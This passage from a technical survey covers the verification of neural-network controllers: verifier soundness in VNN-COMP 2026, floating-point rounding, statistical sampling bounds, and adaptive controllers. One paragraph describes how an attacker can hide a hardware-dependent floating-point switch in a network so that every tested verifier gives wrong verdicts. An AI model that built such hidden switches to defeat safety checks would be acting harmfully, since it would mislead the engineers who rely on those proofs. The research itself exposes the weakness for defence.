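Only one of the 12 problems, a simple car model called the unicycle, includes an explicit error term in its equations. The car's acceleration may be off by up to 0.0001, which by itself could change the speed by at most 0.001 over the 10-second horizon. JuliaReach's developers treat this error as an unknown constant, so their proof does not cover an error that varies during the run, such as one caused by gusts of wind.

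How much a modelling error matters depends on the feedback loop. Suppose that the model predicts xₖ₊₁ = axₖ, but the real plant adds an unknown disturbance of at most W at every step. After k steps, the real state can differ from the prediction by up to

W (1 + |a| + |a|² + … + |a|ᵏ⁻¹).

If a is 0.5, this sum never exceeds 2W. A disturbance of 0.01 at every step then shifts the state by less than 0.02 however long the system runs, and any proof with a larger safety margin still holds. If a is 1.1, the same disturbance can shift the state by 11.6 after 50 steps, which would invalidate almost any proof.

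Engineers can protect a proof by adding the disturbance to the model, but this makes the computed sets larger and "unknown" verdicts more likely. They also need a trustworthy value for W, which has to come from measurements or physical knowledge of the plant because the verifier cannot supply it.

### Can a "safe" verdict be wrong about its own model?

A verifier is a program and may contain bugs. Users can check an "unsafe" verdict fairly easily by running the counterexample, but a "safe" verdict usually comes with nothing comparable to check. Using several tools does not fully solve this problem. If every tool is sound, one proof is enough, so users can combine the regions that different tools have proved safe. But the combined region would also include any region that a faulty tool wrongly reports as safe.

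The best evidence on such mistakes comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for tools that verify networks without a plant. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 tools on 3,373 instances in the main track. The networks are much larger than those in the closed-loop competition. One image classifier has 138 million parameters, and the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, verified all 18 instances for that classifier.

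A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one. Since the true answer is usually unknown, the organisers settle disagreements by checking the counterexample. A tool that wrongly answers "safe" therefore loses points only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

Five of the 13 tools had no incorrect results. α,β-CROWN and CORA had 1 each, SobolBox 2, ACT 10, SuperSimple 14, nnenum 58, NeuralSAT 94 and Agate 955. These totals include invalid or missing counterexamples as well as false "safe" verdicts. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor result to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. SobolBox is not designed to be sound, because it bases its verdicts on samples of a network's outputs.

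Errors were also concentrated in a few benchmarks. NeuralSAT made 86 of its 94 errors, and nnenum 54 of its 58, on one benchmark with 1,080 instances about small text classifiers. On many other benchmarks, neither tool made any errors.

To test soundness more directly, two benchmarks use problems for which the designers know some or all of the answers:

- SAT ReLU turns 100 logic puzzles into networks, much as in the proof that verification is NP-complete. Half the puzzles have a solution, so half the networks are unsafe. Four tools answered all 100 correctly. CORA answered 99 correctly and had one error.
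- SoundnessBench has 60 instances, some with counterexamples that the designers hid from standard search methods. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, Vibecheck 39 and PyRAT 7. CORA found none, but it also had no penalties, which suggests that it left these instances undecided instead of wrongly calling them safe. NeuralSAT had eight errors and α,β-CROWN one.

These results show why failing to find a counterexample is weak evidence of safety, and they show the limits of the competition's checks. On a benchmark of 200 instances with vision transformers, a type of image classifier, ACT reported all 200 as safe, while the next best tool reported 123. ACT may handle these networks better, or some of its 77 extra proofs may be wrong. The lack of penalties is only weak evidence that those proofs are correct, because the designers had removed most instances with known counterexamples and warn that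 the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools.

Tests cannot prove that a verifier is free of bugs. Vibecheck, which came second, had no incorrect results in the main track, but that record covers only the tested instances. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool. A stronger check, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is to require every "safe" verdict to come with a proof that a separate program can verify.

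The closed-loop competition has no penalties or hidden counterexamples of this kind. The main check on its "safe" verdicts is agreement between tools. This is useful, but the tools are not fully independent. For example, CROWN-Reach and immrax both use CROWN to bound the network.

### Rounding and the network that actually runs

Most verifiers analyse a network as if it computed with exact real numbers. But computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited digits, so they round the result of almost every operation. When a property is nearly violated, this rounding can determine the verdict.

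Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that broke the stated conditions by up to a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property safe while another submitted an accepted counterexample to it. The 2026 rules require the input to meet its conditions exactly, and the organisers recompute the output with standard software. If the output misses the forbidden range by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still receives full points, but tools that proved the property safe receive no penalty.

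Suppose an output of 1 or more is forbidden. One tool submits an input for which it computed 1.00001, but the organisers' software computes 0.99995. That tool receives full points, and so does another that returned "safe".

Something similar seems to have happened in a benchmark on adaptive cruise control. α,β-CROWN classified all 50 instances, finding 34 safe and 16 unsafe, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17 unsafe. Vibecheck and PyRAT must therefore each have classified as unsafe at least one instance that α,β-CROWN found safe. No tool received a penalty, probably because of the tolerance rule. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict in such borderline cases can depend on the details of the computation.

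Because of rounding, the network that runs on hardware can also give different outputs from the one that was verified. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the order of operations affects the result. In the common 64-bit floating-point format, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ computed from left to right gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Hardware that adds many numbers in parallel may add them in a different order from one run to the next.

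An attacker can use such a sum as a hidden switch that changes a network's behaviour only on certain hardware. Szász and colleagues built networks with this switch, and every verifier they tested gave wrong verdicts on them.

These were deliberate attacks, and ordinary rounding errors are usually tiny. At a distance of 52 metres, neighbouring numbers in the common 32-bit format are about 4 millionths of a metre apart, which hardly matters if the safety margin is 3 metres. The risk is greater for a controller that compares scores to choose between separate commands, such as "turn left" and "turn right". If two scores are almost equal, a rounding error can change the command, which may lead to a very different path.

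One remedy is to verify the program that runs the network, including its number format and order of operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that general software verifiers perform poorly on large networks and that earlier studies found many incorrect results in some settings. Another option is to run the controller in fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point. Szász and colleagues note that this bounds the rounding error, so a verifier can include it in the proof.

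## What can sampling establish, and what does it leave open?

An engineer can simulate the closed loop from a sample of configurations instead of computing a set that encloses every possible run. This avoids over-approximation and works for any network that a computer can run. However, sampling can only prove that the system is unsafe, which takes one bad run. It cannot prove safety, however many runs are good.

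Falsification tools can score each run by its smallest safety margin and then try new starting points close to those of the worst runs. This often finds failures sooner than random sampling. But if it finds none, we can't draw a simple conclusion about the probability of failure, because the search used earlier results to choose later runs.

### The zero-failure bound

Random runs that all end safely do support such a statement. Suppose an engineer draws N configurations independently from a fixed probability distribution over the initial set and simulates each one. Let p be the probability that a configuration drawn in this way leads to a failure. One run is safe with probability 1 − p, so all N are safe with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. If p were ε or more, this probability would be at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. The engineer therefore chooses N so that

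(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β,

where β is a small accepted risk of error. If no run fails, the engineer can state with confidence 1 − β that p is below ε.

Taking logarithms gives N ≥ ln(1/β) / (−ln(1 − ε)). For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁶, this is 13.8155 / 0.0010005 = 13,808.6, so the engineer needs 13,809 runs. Lowering β to 10⁻⁹ raises the number only to 20,713. If β stays at 10⁻⁶ and ε drops to 10⁻⁶, the number rises to about 13.8 million, because N grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε.

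The formula does not include the number of state variables or the size of the network. This is sampling's main advantage over splitting, where the crude interval method needed about 595 million cells to cover six variables.

The confidence level describes the sampling procedure. If p were 0.001 or more, at most one batch in a million would contain no failures. This does not mean that the controller is safe with probability 0.999999.

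### What a clean batch leaves open

Even when the probability of failure is below ε, every run from a small region of starting conditions can fail. In the cruise-control problem, a box that spans 17 per cent of each of the four starting ranges takes up 0.17⁴, or 0.08 per cent, of the initial set, yet it covers 3.4 metres of the lead car's possible positions. If every start in this box led to a violation, 13,809 uniform samples with no violations would still support the correct conclusion that p is below 0.001.

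The aircraft system that Bak and Tran analysed had an average of 0.07 unsafe runs per 1.5 million simulated encounters, so about 93 per cent of batches of that size would contain no failure. With β = 10⁻⁶, a batch with no failures shows that p, the probability of an unsafe run, is below about 9 in a million. The true value is about 5 in 100 million, so this bound is correct even though the system is unsafe.

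The bound also holds only for the distribution the engineer sampled. Suppose the failing starts make up 0.005 per cent of the initial set by volume but 5 per cent of the situations drivers meet. A uniform test of 13,809 runs would find no failures about half the time. If no start is more than c times as likely in operation as in the sample, the failure probability in operation is at most c × ε. Calculating c requires knowledge of operating conditions, which simulating the controller cannot supply.

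### Statistical model checking

Some models behave randomly even from a fixed start, for example because of sensor noise. Statistical model checking simulates such a model many times to estimate the probability that it meets a requirement. *On the Impact of Applying Machine Learning in the Decision-Making* (Gheibi, Weyns and Quin, 2021) describes the usual result as an estimate with an error margin, p ± ε, and a confidence level. The method assumes that the runs are independent and that the model's probabilities are right.

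Estimating an unknown probability takes far more runs than confirming that failures are rare. By Hoeffding's inequality, ln(2/β) / (2ε²) runs are enough for any value of p. With ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁶, that is about 7.3 million runs, compared with 13,809 for the zero-failure bound.

Often the engineer only needs to know whether a failure rate is below some limit. A sequential test answers this question and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2017), in *How to Learn a Model Checker*, use a standard version, the sequential probability ratio test. For a limit of 0.2 per cent, it can compare two hypotheses: that the failure rate is at most 0.1 per cent, or that it is at least 0.3 per cent. The test keeps a ratio that starts at 1 and measures how much better the higher rate explains the results:

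- Each good run multiplies the ratio by 0.997/0.999, which lowers it slightly.
- Each failure multiplies it by 0.003/0.001 = 3.
- If the ratio falls to 0.01/0.99, the test accepts the lower rate. If it rises to 0.99/0.01, the test accepts the higher rate.

These thresholds keep the probability of either error at about 1 per cent. If no run fails, the test ends after about 2,300 runs, and each failure adds roughly 550. If the true rate lies between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent, the test may give either answer.

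### The scenario approach

The scenario approach uses sampled runs to construct a set and then limits the probability that a new run falls outside it. It chooses the smallest set of a given shape, such as an ellipse, that contains all the sampled states. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, give its assumptions as independent samples from one distribution and a convex optimisation problem, which means roughly that any local best solution is also the overall best. If the shape has n adjustable numbers, the guarantee requires

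Σ (N choose i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summed over i from 0 to n − 1.

With n = 1, only the term (1 − ε)ᴺ remains, which is the zero-failure bound. The adjustable number could be the smallest margin in the sample. If the smallest margin in 13,809 cruise-control runs is 2 metres, then with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶ a new run has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of a margin below 2 metres. An ellipse in two dimensions has five adjustable numbers and needs more runs, about 23,400 for the same ε and β, because a more flexible shape can fit the particular sample more closely.

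A simpler alternative, the holdout method, tests a finished set on fresh runs and counts how many fall outside it. The engineer can obtain the set in any way. If none of the runs fall outside, the zero-failure bound applies again. If one does, the same guarantee requires about 16,700 runs instead of 13,809. A run outside the set is not necessarily unsafe, since the set may lie well away from the danger zone.

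### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses errors or margins from past runs to set a limit for the next one. Suppose an engineer simulates 99 random runs, records the smallest margin in each and finds that the fifth-lowest is 2.4 metres. If the next run comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has a 5 per cent chance of being among the lowest five, so there is a 95 per cent chance that its smallest margin will be at least 2.4 metres.

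This argument requires only that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. It does not require a model of the plant or any assumption about the shape of the distribution. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) meets the requirement for a neural controller by drawing a new random start and new disturbances for every run. Successive states within one run are generally not exchangeable, and separate runs may not be either if the controller learns between them.

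The 95 per cent is an average over all batches of 99 runs the engineer might have drawn. For a particular batch, the true probability typically differs from 95 per cent by about 2 percentage points. Dietrich and colleagues calculated that they needed 72,347 runs to keep the difference within half a percentage point with β = 10⁻⁹.

Dietrich and colleagues compared the holdout method with conformal prediction on the Duffing oscillator, a simple system that can behave chaotically. They fitted an ellipse to the end points of 1,500 runs. With 15,000 fresh runs and β = 10⁻⁹, the holdout method gave an average upper bound of 0.73 per cent on the probability of a run ending outside the ellipse. Conformal prediction gave a looser bound of 0.84 per cent, because they had to fix its error rate before seeing the data and so had to allow for every possible number of runs outside the ellipse.

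Conformal prediction can also make a good set worse for safety. Dietrich and colleagues asked for 95 per cent coverage and used 1,047 runs. The original ellipse already contained more than 95 per cent of runs, so the method shrank it. The smaller set met the target but left out more of the possible states. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) adds that a conformal set need not be close to the full reachable set. The few runs outside it may end far away, possibly in the unsafe set.

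### Predicting verdicts for untested configurations

The methods so far give one probability for the whole range. An engineer may also want to know which configurations are safe, including those that nobody has simulated. A classifier can learn this from examples.

*Active Sampling-Based Binary Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to an adaptive controller that learns during operation. The plant has two unknown constants, θ₁ between −8 and 8 and θ₂ between −10 and 10. The controller estimates them while making the plant follow a reference path for 40 seconds. The plant's position must always stay within 1 unit of the reference. Theory guarantees that the tracking error eventually disappears, but not that it stays small in the meantime. Each simulation includes the controller's learning, so the "safe" and "unsafe" labels account for it.

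The procedure starts with 50 random simulations and uses them to train a support vector machine, a standard classifier that draws a boundary between two groups of points. It then simulates ten more conditions, spread out near the current boundary, where predictions are least certain, and retrains the classifier. Twenty of these rounds bring the total to 250 simulations.

Quindlen and colleagues checked the result against a grid of 36,400 conditions. The classifier mislabelled 2.58 per cent of them. These errors included about 470 unsafe conditions, or 1.30 per cent of the grid, that it labelled "safe". They then retrained it with a penalty five times as high for false "safe" labels as for false "unsafe" ones. This removed all the false "safe" labels on the grid but raised the total error to 9.50 per cent.

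A separate test on 250 random conditions also found no false "safe" labels after the change. By the zero-failure bound, that test alone shows with 95 per cent confidence only that such errors make up less than about 1.2 per cent of conditions. The full grid is stronger evidence, but nobody would have it in practice, because simulating every grid point would make the classifier unnecessary.

An earlier proof for the same controller used a barrier certificate, a function that defines a region the system cannot leave, much like an inductive invariant. The certificate never classifies an unsafe condition as safe, but it failed to cover 35 per cent of the safe conditions. The only suitable functions available for this type of controller were quadratic, and they could not match the true boundary between safe and unsafe conditions.

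Choosing simulations actively saves many runs. In a harder version of the problem, with four uncertain quantities and a limit on the control force, the classifier mislabelled 5.17 per cent of 1.285 million grid points after 500 actively chosen simulations, compared with 9.16 per cent when the simulations were chosen at random. But actively chosen runs are not a representative sample, so a reliable estimate of the classifier's error needs a separate random sample. Quindlen (2018), in *Data-Driven Methods for Statistical Verification of Uncertain Nonlinear Systems*, found that cross-validation, which tests a classifier on parts of its own training data, gave misleading results for actively chosen runs because the points cluster near the boundary, where errors are most common.

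### Using prediction confidence

A "safe" or "unsafe" label discards information about how close a run came to failure. Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Active Sampling for Closed-loop Statistical Verification of Uncertain Nonlinear Systems*, therefore recorded the smallest margin in each run. They used Gaussian process regression to predict this margin for untested conditions, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. If the predicted margin is μ and its standard deviation is σ, the estimated probability that the condition is safe is

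½ + ½ erf(μ / (σ√2)),

where erf is the error function, which gives probabilities for the bell curve. A predicted margin of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2 gives 93 per cent. If more simulations nearby reduce the standard deviation to 0.1, the probability rises to 99.9 per cent.

The procedure uses this probability to choose the next simulations, favouring conditions where it is close to 50 per cent. On the adaptive controller, with a grid of 40,401 conditions and 350 simulations, this reduced the average error by 24 per cent compared with the best alternative selection method.

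Prediction confidence also divides the range into probably safe, probably unsafe, and doubtful conditions. In Quindlen's thesis, fewer than 5 per cent of the predictions with at least 95 per cent confidence were wrong. Raising the required confidence to 90 per cent removed many, but not all, of the wrong "safe" labels.

The doubtful part resembles a verifier's "unknown" verdict, but the "probably safe" part has not been proved safe. The probabilities depend on assumptions about how quickly the margin changes from one condition to the next, and the procedure has to estimate this rate from the same simulations. When Quindlen and colleagues kept their initial estimates fixed, the error could increase even as they added data.

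### Neural state classification

A neural network can also act as the classifier. In *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems*, Phan, Paoletti and colleagues (2018) trained networks with three layers of ten neurons to predict whether a system could reach an unsafe state within a time limit. Each prediction took about a millisecond, fast enough for use during operation. The training labels came from a simulator or from dReal, the solver that allows a tolerance δ.

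The tests covered six systems with between 2 and 29 variables, including a pendulum, a quadcopter, a cruise controller and a car's powertrain. The most serious error is a false negative, in which the network classifies a state as safe although the system can reach an unsafe state from it. The best networks classified between 99.25 and 99.98 per cent of test states correctly, with false-negative rates from 0.33 per cent down to 0. The powertrain was the hardest case, with a false-negative rate of 1.28 per cent after training on 20,000 states and 0.33 per cent after training on a million.

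The false-negative rates are shares of all test states, not of the unsafe ones. In the pendulum test from the 2017 paper, only 12.5 per cent of states were unsafe, so one network's false-negative rate of 0.07 per cent means that it missed about one unsafe state in 180. Even when 10,000 test states produce no false negatives, the 99 per cent confidence interval that Phan and colleagues give for the rate extends to 0.067 per cent.

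The 2018 study used sequential tests to check whether networks and other classifiers had an accuracy of at least 99.7 per cent and a false-negative rate of at most 0.2 per cent. The tests covered four systems, leaving out the helicopter and the powertrain because results for those two with 20,000 training states were clearly too poor. Only one of the six types of classifier, a deep network with sigmoid neurons, passed every test. Most tests needed fewer than 10,000 samples.

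Phan and colleagues tried to reduce false negatives by searching for them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most promising candidates. They then retrained the network on the errors they found and searched again. For the neuron model, the quadcopter and the helicopter, the search found no more false negatives after five to ten rounds, although false alarms increased slightly. For the powertrain, it still found about 70 per round, and after 150 rounds the false-negative rate had fallen from 0.33 to 0.15 per cent. The theorem that this process removes all false negatives assumes that the search always finds one if any exist, which is difficult to guarantee.

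Phan and colleagues' results also depended on which states they tested. When they drew test states from simulated operation and included such states in training, accuracy on the powertrain rose from 96.68 to 100 per cent, but accuracy on the cruise controller fell from 99.95 to 99.14 per cent. They attribute the powertrain result to a distribution that favours easy states. Errors concentrate near the boundary between safe and unsafe states, so accuracy there can be much lower even when the average is high.

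A predictor trained on statistical estimates inherits their errors. Gheibi and colleagues show that, for software that reconfigures itself, the predictor's expected error adds to the error of the simulations used to check its choices, while the confidence levels multiply. If both levels are 95 per cent, the combined confidence is about 90 per cent.

### Combining samples with proofs

A set-based proof covers every configuration, however unlikely, but the tool may return "unknown". Sampling always produces a result, but failures may remain in some small part of the range. Xie and Alanwar could not verify their pendulum, but they recorded 50,000 safe runs. If the starts of those runs were independent random draws, the failure probability is below 0.03 per cent with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶, which is useful to know but does not change the verdict to "safe".

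Recent work combines the two approaches when the plant's equations are unknown. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026), Ma, Kantaros and colleagues use conformal prediction to compute an interval for the plant's behaviour at each step. They then use reachability analysis to check safety for every behaviour inside these intervals. They also train controllers to extend the horizon over which this guarantee holds, and test the method on seven problems, including lane following and drone control. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) similarly combines the two approaches for systems that rely on perception.

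The reachability part of such a method covers every value inside the intervals, but the intervals are correct only with a certain probability. If each interval has a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong over 50 steps can be as high as 5 per cent. Lowering the error probability per step widens the intervals, which makes an "unknown" verdict more likely.

When the equations are known, a proof can cover one part of the initial set and sampling the rest. Suppose 13,809 random configurations, drawn from the 9.7 per cent of the aircraft problem that Clavière and colleagues left unproved, produced no failures. With confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶, fewer than 0.1 per cent of the configurations in that part would be unsafe, or less than 0.01 per cent of the whole set. Sampling the whole set would take about 142,000 runs to reach the same limit.

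## What changes when the controller keeps learning after it has been verified?

Most of the proofs described so far treat the controller's weights, the parameters that training adjusts, as constants. If learning changes the weights during operation, a verifier must also track them as part of the system's state.

### The weights become part of the state

A network the size of the cruise controller's has 1,821 parameters: 120 in the first hidden layer, 420 in each of the next four and 21 in the output layer. If all of them can change, the number of state variables rises from six to 1,827. Two equations describe each step:

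xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, θₖ)

θₖ₊₁ = g(xₖ, θₖ)

The first gives the plant's next state under a controller with weights θ, and the second is the learning rule.

The initial set also grows, because it has to include the starting weights. The manufacturer knows these exactly for a newly released controller. But a controller that keeps what it has learned starts its second trip with weights that depend on the first, so a proof for later trips must cover all the weights that earlier trips could have produced. Dividing this set into cells is infeasible, because halving the range of every weight once gives 2¹⁸²¹, or about 10⁵⁴⁸, cells.

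A proof for the old weights does not apply to new ones, because the verifier bounded only the old network's commands. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the plant is xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + uₖ, and the controller u = −0.5x halves the state at every step. Suppose learning changes the 0.5 to 2.5. Each step now multiplies the state by −1.5, so a state that starts at 1 moves to −1.5 and then to 2.25, which is beyond the safety limit of 2.

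If the weights change only between trips, the manufacturer can verify each release as a new frozen controller, perhaps under a change plan that a regulator has approved in advance. Changes during operation are harder to verify, because switching between two controllers can destabilise a system even if each one stabilises it alone (Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate, *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps*, 2026).

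In an invented example, the state is two numbers, (p, q), and either is dangerous above 5. Controller A makes the next state (2q, 0), and controller B makes it (0, 2p). From (1, 1), A alone leads to (2, 0) and then (0, 0), and B alone leads to (0, 2) and then (0, 0). But if the two take turns from (0, 1), starting with A, the state goes to (2, 0), (0, 4) and then (8, 0), with the nonzero number doubling at each step.

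One way to avoid this problem is to find a single inductive invariant that works for a whole range of weights. In the one-dimensional example with u = −θx, any θ between 0 and 2 multiplies the state by a number between −1 and 1. The state therefore cannot leave the interval [−1, 1], even if θ changes at every step. This proof holds for any learning rule, as long as something keeps θ between 0 and 2.

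### Why aviation met the problem early

Adaptive controllers appeal to aircraft designers because they can compensate for damage, such as the loss of part of a wing. NASA has flown a modified F-15 with an adaptive controller that uses a neural network. But adaptation can also cause accidents. Tiwari notes in *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems* (2010) that it can excite motions the model leaves out, and gives the 1967 crash of an X-15 as an example.

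According to Jacklin (2006), a presentation from NASA's Ames Research Center titled *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools for the Certification of Learning*, US aviation certification rules did not yet address adaptive systems. One concern was whether software would behave in service as it did in testing. A learning algorithm usually does, in a narrow sense, because the same starting weights and inputs produce the same outputs. But nobody can predict the damage or weather it will learn from, and the controller may have to restart in mid-flight.

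Jacklin also warned that no method could guarantee that learning would reach the best weights within a given time. Smooth flight can make learning worse, because when the aircraft's real movements are very small, sensor noise dominates the data and the controller learns from the noise. Jacklin suggested switching learning off when it is not needed, or keeping the system moving enough to produce useful data.

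Tiwari found a related failure in recursive least squares, a standard way to estimate a plant's unknown parameters from measurements. If the measurements never vary in the direction of the remaining error, they contain no information about it, and the estimate stays wrong. When the measurements fluctuated randomly by 0.1 per cent, the estimate was still 10 per cent off after 10,000 updates. The measurements in Tiwari's aircraft model were close to this worst case.

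The controller's software can also be hard to check exhaustively. Thompson, Davies and Gundy-Burlet (2010), in *Hybrid Decompositional Verification for Discovering Failures in Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, studied a research version of NASA's adaptive controller. In one attempt to find faults, they used a model checker, a program that explores all the states the software can reach. The checker ran out of memory during the first pass through the control loop, while the networks were still learning. Without the networks, it completed several passes before running out.

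Thompson and colleagues also ran 487 simulations with different controller settings. Slightly more than half produced invalid numbers, but none did when they removed the networks. By testing the roll-axis network separately, they traced the fault to an exponential function whose input had no upper limit, and fixed it by adding one. A proof about the controller's equations might not have revealed this fault, because the exponential of a real number is always finite but can be too large for a computer to store.

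### What Tiwari proved about an adaptive controller

The F-15 controller uses model-reference adaptive control. A reference model calculates how the aircraft should respond to the pilot, and an ordinary controller corrects any difference between that response and the actual motion. A network adds a correction for damage. Its output is a weighted sum of fixed functions, which take inputs such as the rotation rates. A learning rule continuously changes the weights according to the remaining error.

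For one axis, such as roll, let e be the tracking error, s the error accumulated over time, and m the difference between the network's correction and the actual effect of the damage. Tiwari's model then becomes

e′ = −Kₚe − Kᵢs + m, with s′ = e,

where Kₚ and Kᵢ are fixed settings of the ordinary controller and a prime denotes the rate of change.

Tiwari wanted to prove that the tracking error keeps returning to a small value. The method, bounded verification, looks for a proof of a fixed form, called a template, in which only a few numbers are missing. The template for the assumption was m² ≤ a, and the one for the guarantee was e² ≤ c. The proof itself used a Lyapunov function, a kind of energy that must fall while the error is large:

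V = e² + bs².

The task is then to decide whether there exist positive numbers a, b, c and ε such that, for all values of e, s and m, V falls at a rate of more than ε whenever m² ≤ a and e² > c. This condition is an exists-forall formula because the same numbers must work in every case. The program QEPCAD found a = 1, b = 10, c = 1 and ε = 1.

A reader can check this result by hand. The rate of change of V is

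V′ = −2Kₚe² + 2(b − Kᵢ)es + 2em.

The middle term disappears if b equals Kᵢ. With Kₚ = 5 and Kᵢ = 10, the rate is −10e² + 2em, which is below −8 whenever |e| is above 1 and |m| is at most 1. V cannot fall below zero, so |e| must eventually return to 1 or less. The published numbers fit these settings, but the paper lists Kᵢ as 12.25, 6.25 and 4 on the three axes. Each axis therefore needs its own b, but the result still holds with the same a, c and ε.

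Tiwari obtained three results:

- If m² never exceeds 1, e² always returns to 1 or less. This holds for any starting weights, any functions in the network and any kind of damage.
- Without an assumption about m, e² always returns to at most 0.05m², at least in the limit.
- With the learning rule included, the errors die away and the weights stay bounded, provided that the damage and the network's functions stay constant.

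The first result covers many unknowns, but it assumes learning works, because m² ≤ 1 means the network already compensates for most of the damage. The second drops this assumption, but a network that learns badly makes m large and the bound loose. Only the third analyses learning itself. Tiwari describes treating the functions as constant as a strong assumption, and functions of the rotation rates would change whenever the aircraft manoeuvres.

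### Bounded behaviour and safety

None of these results proves that the aircraft avoids a particular set of states. The first allows the error to exceed 1 any number of times, provided it comes back each time. If e starts at 3 and s at 1, V starts at 19. The proof shows that V falls while the error is above 1, but this does not rule out e reaching √19, or about 4.4, before it comes back. If an error of 4 would break the wing, the proof does not establish safety.

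Stability and safety are separate properties. A stable system settles and stays within some bound, which may be large or unknown. The bound proves safety only if someone can calculate it and the region within it contains no unsafe states.

Prasanth, Chen and colleagues addressed this gap in 2004 in *Approximate Verification of a Class of Adaptive Control Systems*. They observed that designers usually prove that the tracking error eventually disappears, then adjust the controller in simulation and hope that the error never gets too large before then. Quindlen and colleagues later checked this transient error by sampling, whereas Prasanth and colleagues computed an over-approximation of the reachable set, with the error in the learned parameters as part of the state. For an aircraft's three rotation rates, their model has 15 variables: the three rates, three estimation errors and nine parameter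 errors.

The method looks for a polynomial v whose rate of increase never exceeds |w|², where w contains all outside inputs, such as gusts and pilot commands. Prasanth and colleagues assume that |w|² adds up to less than 1 over the whole run. v can then rise by at most 1 during a run, so any state where v is more than 1 above its highest value in the initial set is unreachable. If all the remaining states lie within the required limits, the adaptive system is safe from every start in the initial set, so the method is sound.

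Finding a suitable polynomial takes a lot of computation. The program builds it from products of simple functions, two for each variable. With 15 state variables and, say, six inputs, there are about 163,000 products of degree 4 or less and about 12 million of degree 6 or less. Prasanth and colleagues could not find a useful limit on how many products a proof might need.

### Keeping the weights inside a certified box

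More recent methods avoid following the weights over time by restricting how they can change. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, start from a controller that already behaves safely and compute a box of weights around its current ones. All later learning has to stay inside the box. The method has three steps:

1. The designer writes a rule that labels an action unsafe in a given state if it could lead directly to a dangerous state.
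2. A program looks for the largest box of weights for which the network always prefers a safe action. It uses interval arithmetic, with an interval for every weight.
3. After every learning step, the program moves any weight that has left the box back to the nearest edge. If a weight may vary from 0.75 to 0.85 and learning raises it to 0.9, it becomes 0.85.

The network gives each action a probability, and the controller takes the most probable one. In a state with M safe actions, the program requires their combined probability to exceed M/(M + 1). With two safe actions, the total must exceed 2/3, so at least one of them has a probability above 1/3. The unsafe actions together have less than 1/3, so the controller chooses a safe one. The test can also reject a safe network. If the safe actions have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 and an unsafe one has 0.40, the controller still chooses a safe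 action, but the safe total of 0.60 is below 2/3.

This guarantee covers safety, not just stability, for every safe starting state and all future time. It holds even if the weights change at every step, because any weights in the box lead to a safe action in any state. However, it assumes a finite number of states, each with at least one safe action. A car breaks the second assumption if it is too close to an obstacle for braking to prevent a crash. The designer would have to find all such states beforehand and label them as dangerous too.

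The guarantee also covers only the original task. Anisimov and colleagues trained controllers to cross a four-by-four grid with holes in it, then retrained them on a grid with the holes in different places. After ordinary retraining, an average of only 10 per cent of runs on the original grid were safe. A standard method that discourages changes to important weights raised this to 60 per cent, and the certified box kept it at 100 per cent. With all three methods, the controllers learned to cross the new grid every time, but there was no proof that they would avoid its holes.

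On larger grids of up to eight by eight, the certified box began to limit how well the controller learned the new task. Interval arithmetic also becomes less precise with larger networks, which shrinks the box. The method prevents a controller from forgetting safe behaviour in small, fully known environments, but it does not yet apply to continuous plants such as cars.

### Limiting when and how strongly the controller may change

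Saccani and colleagues do work with continuous states, but they guarantee stability instead of safety. Their method uses gains, which limit how strongly a system responds to its inputs. If a controller has a gain of 4, the overall size of its commands is at most four times that of the disturbances it responds to. The controller may change only when

γ(F) × (γ(M) + 1) × |x| ≤ r,

where γ(F) is the plant's gain, γ(M) is the new controller's gain, |x| is the current distance from the target state and r is a budget for this update.

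Suppose the plant's gain is 2 and the budget is 2. When the state is 0.2 from the target, the new controller may have a gain of up to 4. At 1.2, no controller satisfies the condition, so the old one stays in place. The system can try an update at fixed times or wait until the state is close enough to the target.

The condition works because each new controller starts afresh from the current state, which has the same effect as a sudden push of size |x|. The budget limits how much motion this push can add. If the budgets shrink quickly enough, for example 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, their total stays finite however many updates there are. Stability does not require the learning algorithm to find a good controller.

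The guarantee holds from any starting state, but the plant must already be stable or be stabilised first by a simple fixed controller. The engineer also needs an accurate model and an upper limit on the plant's gain. Saccani and colleagues leave protection against modelling errors to future work.

In one simulation, two robots had to pass through a narrow valley, and the controller could change every two steps. Over 50 runs, this reduced the average combined penalty for distance from the target, effort and closeness to obstacles by 35.1 per cent compared with a controller trained in advance. The reduction was 40.3 per cent with sudden pushes that the earlier training had not included.

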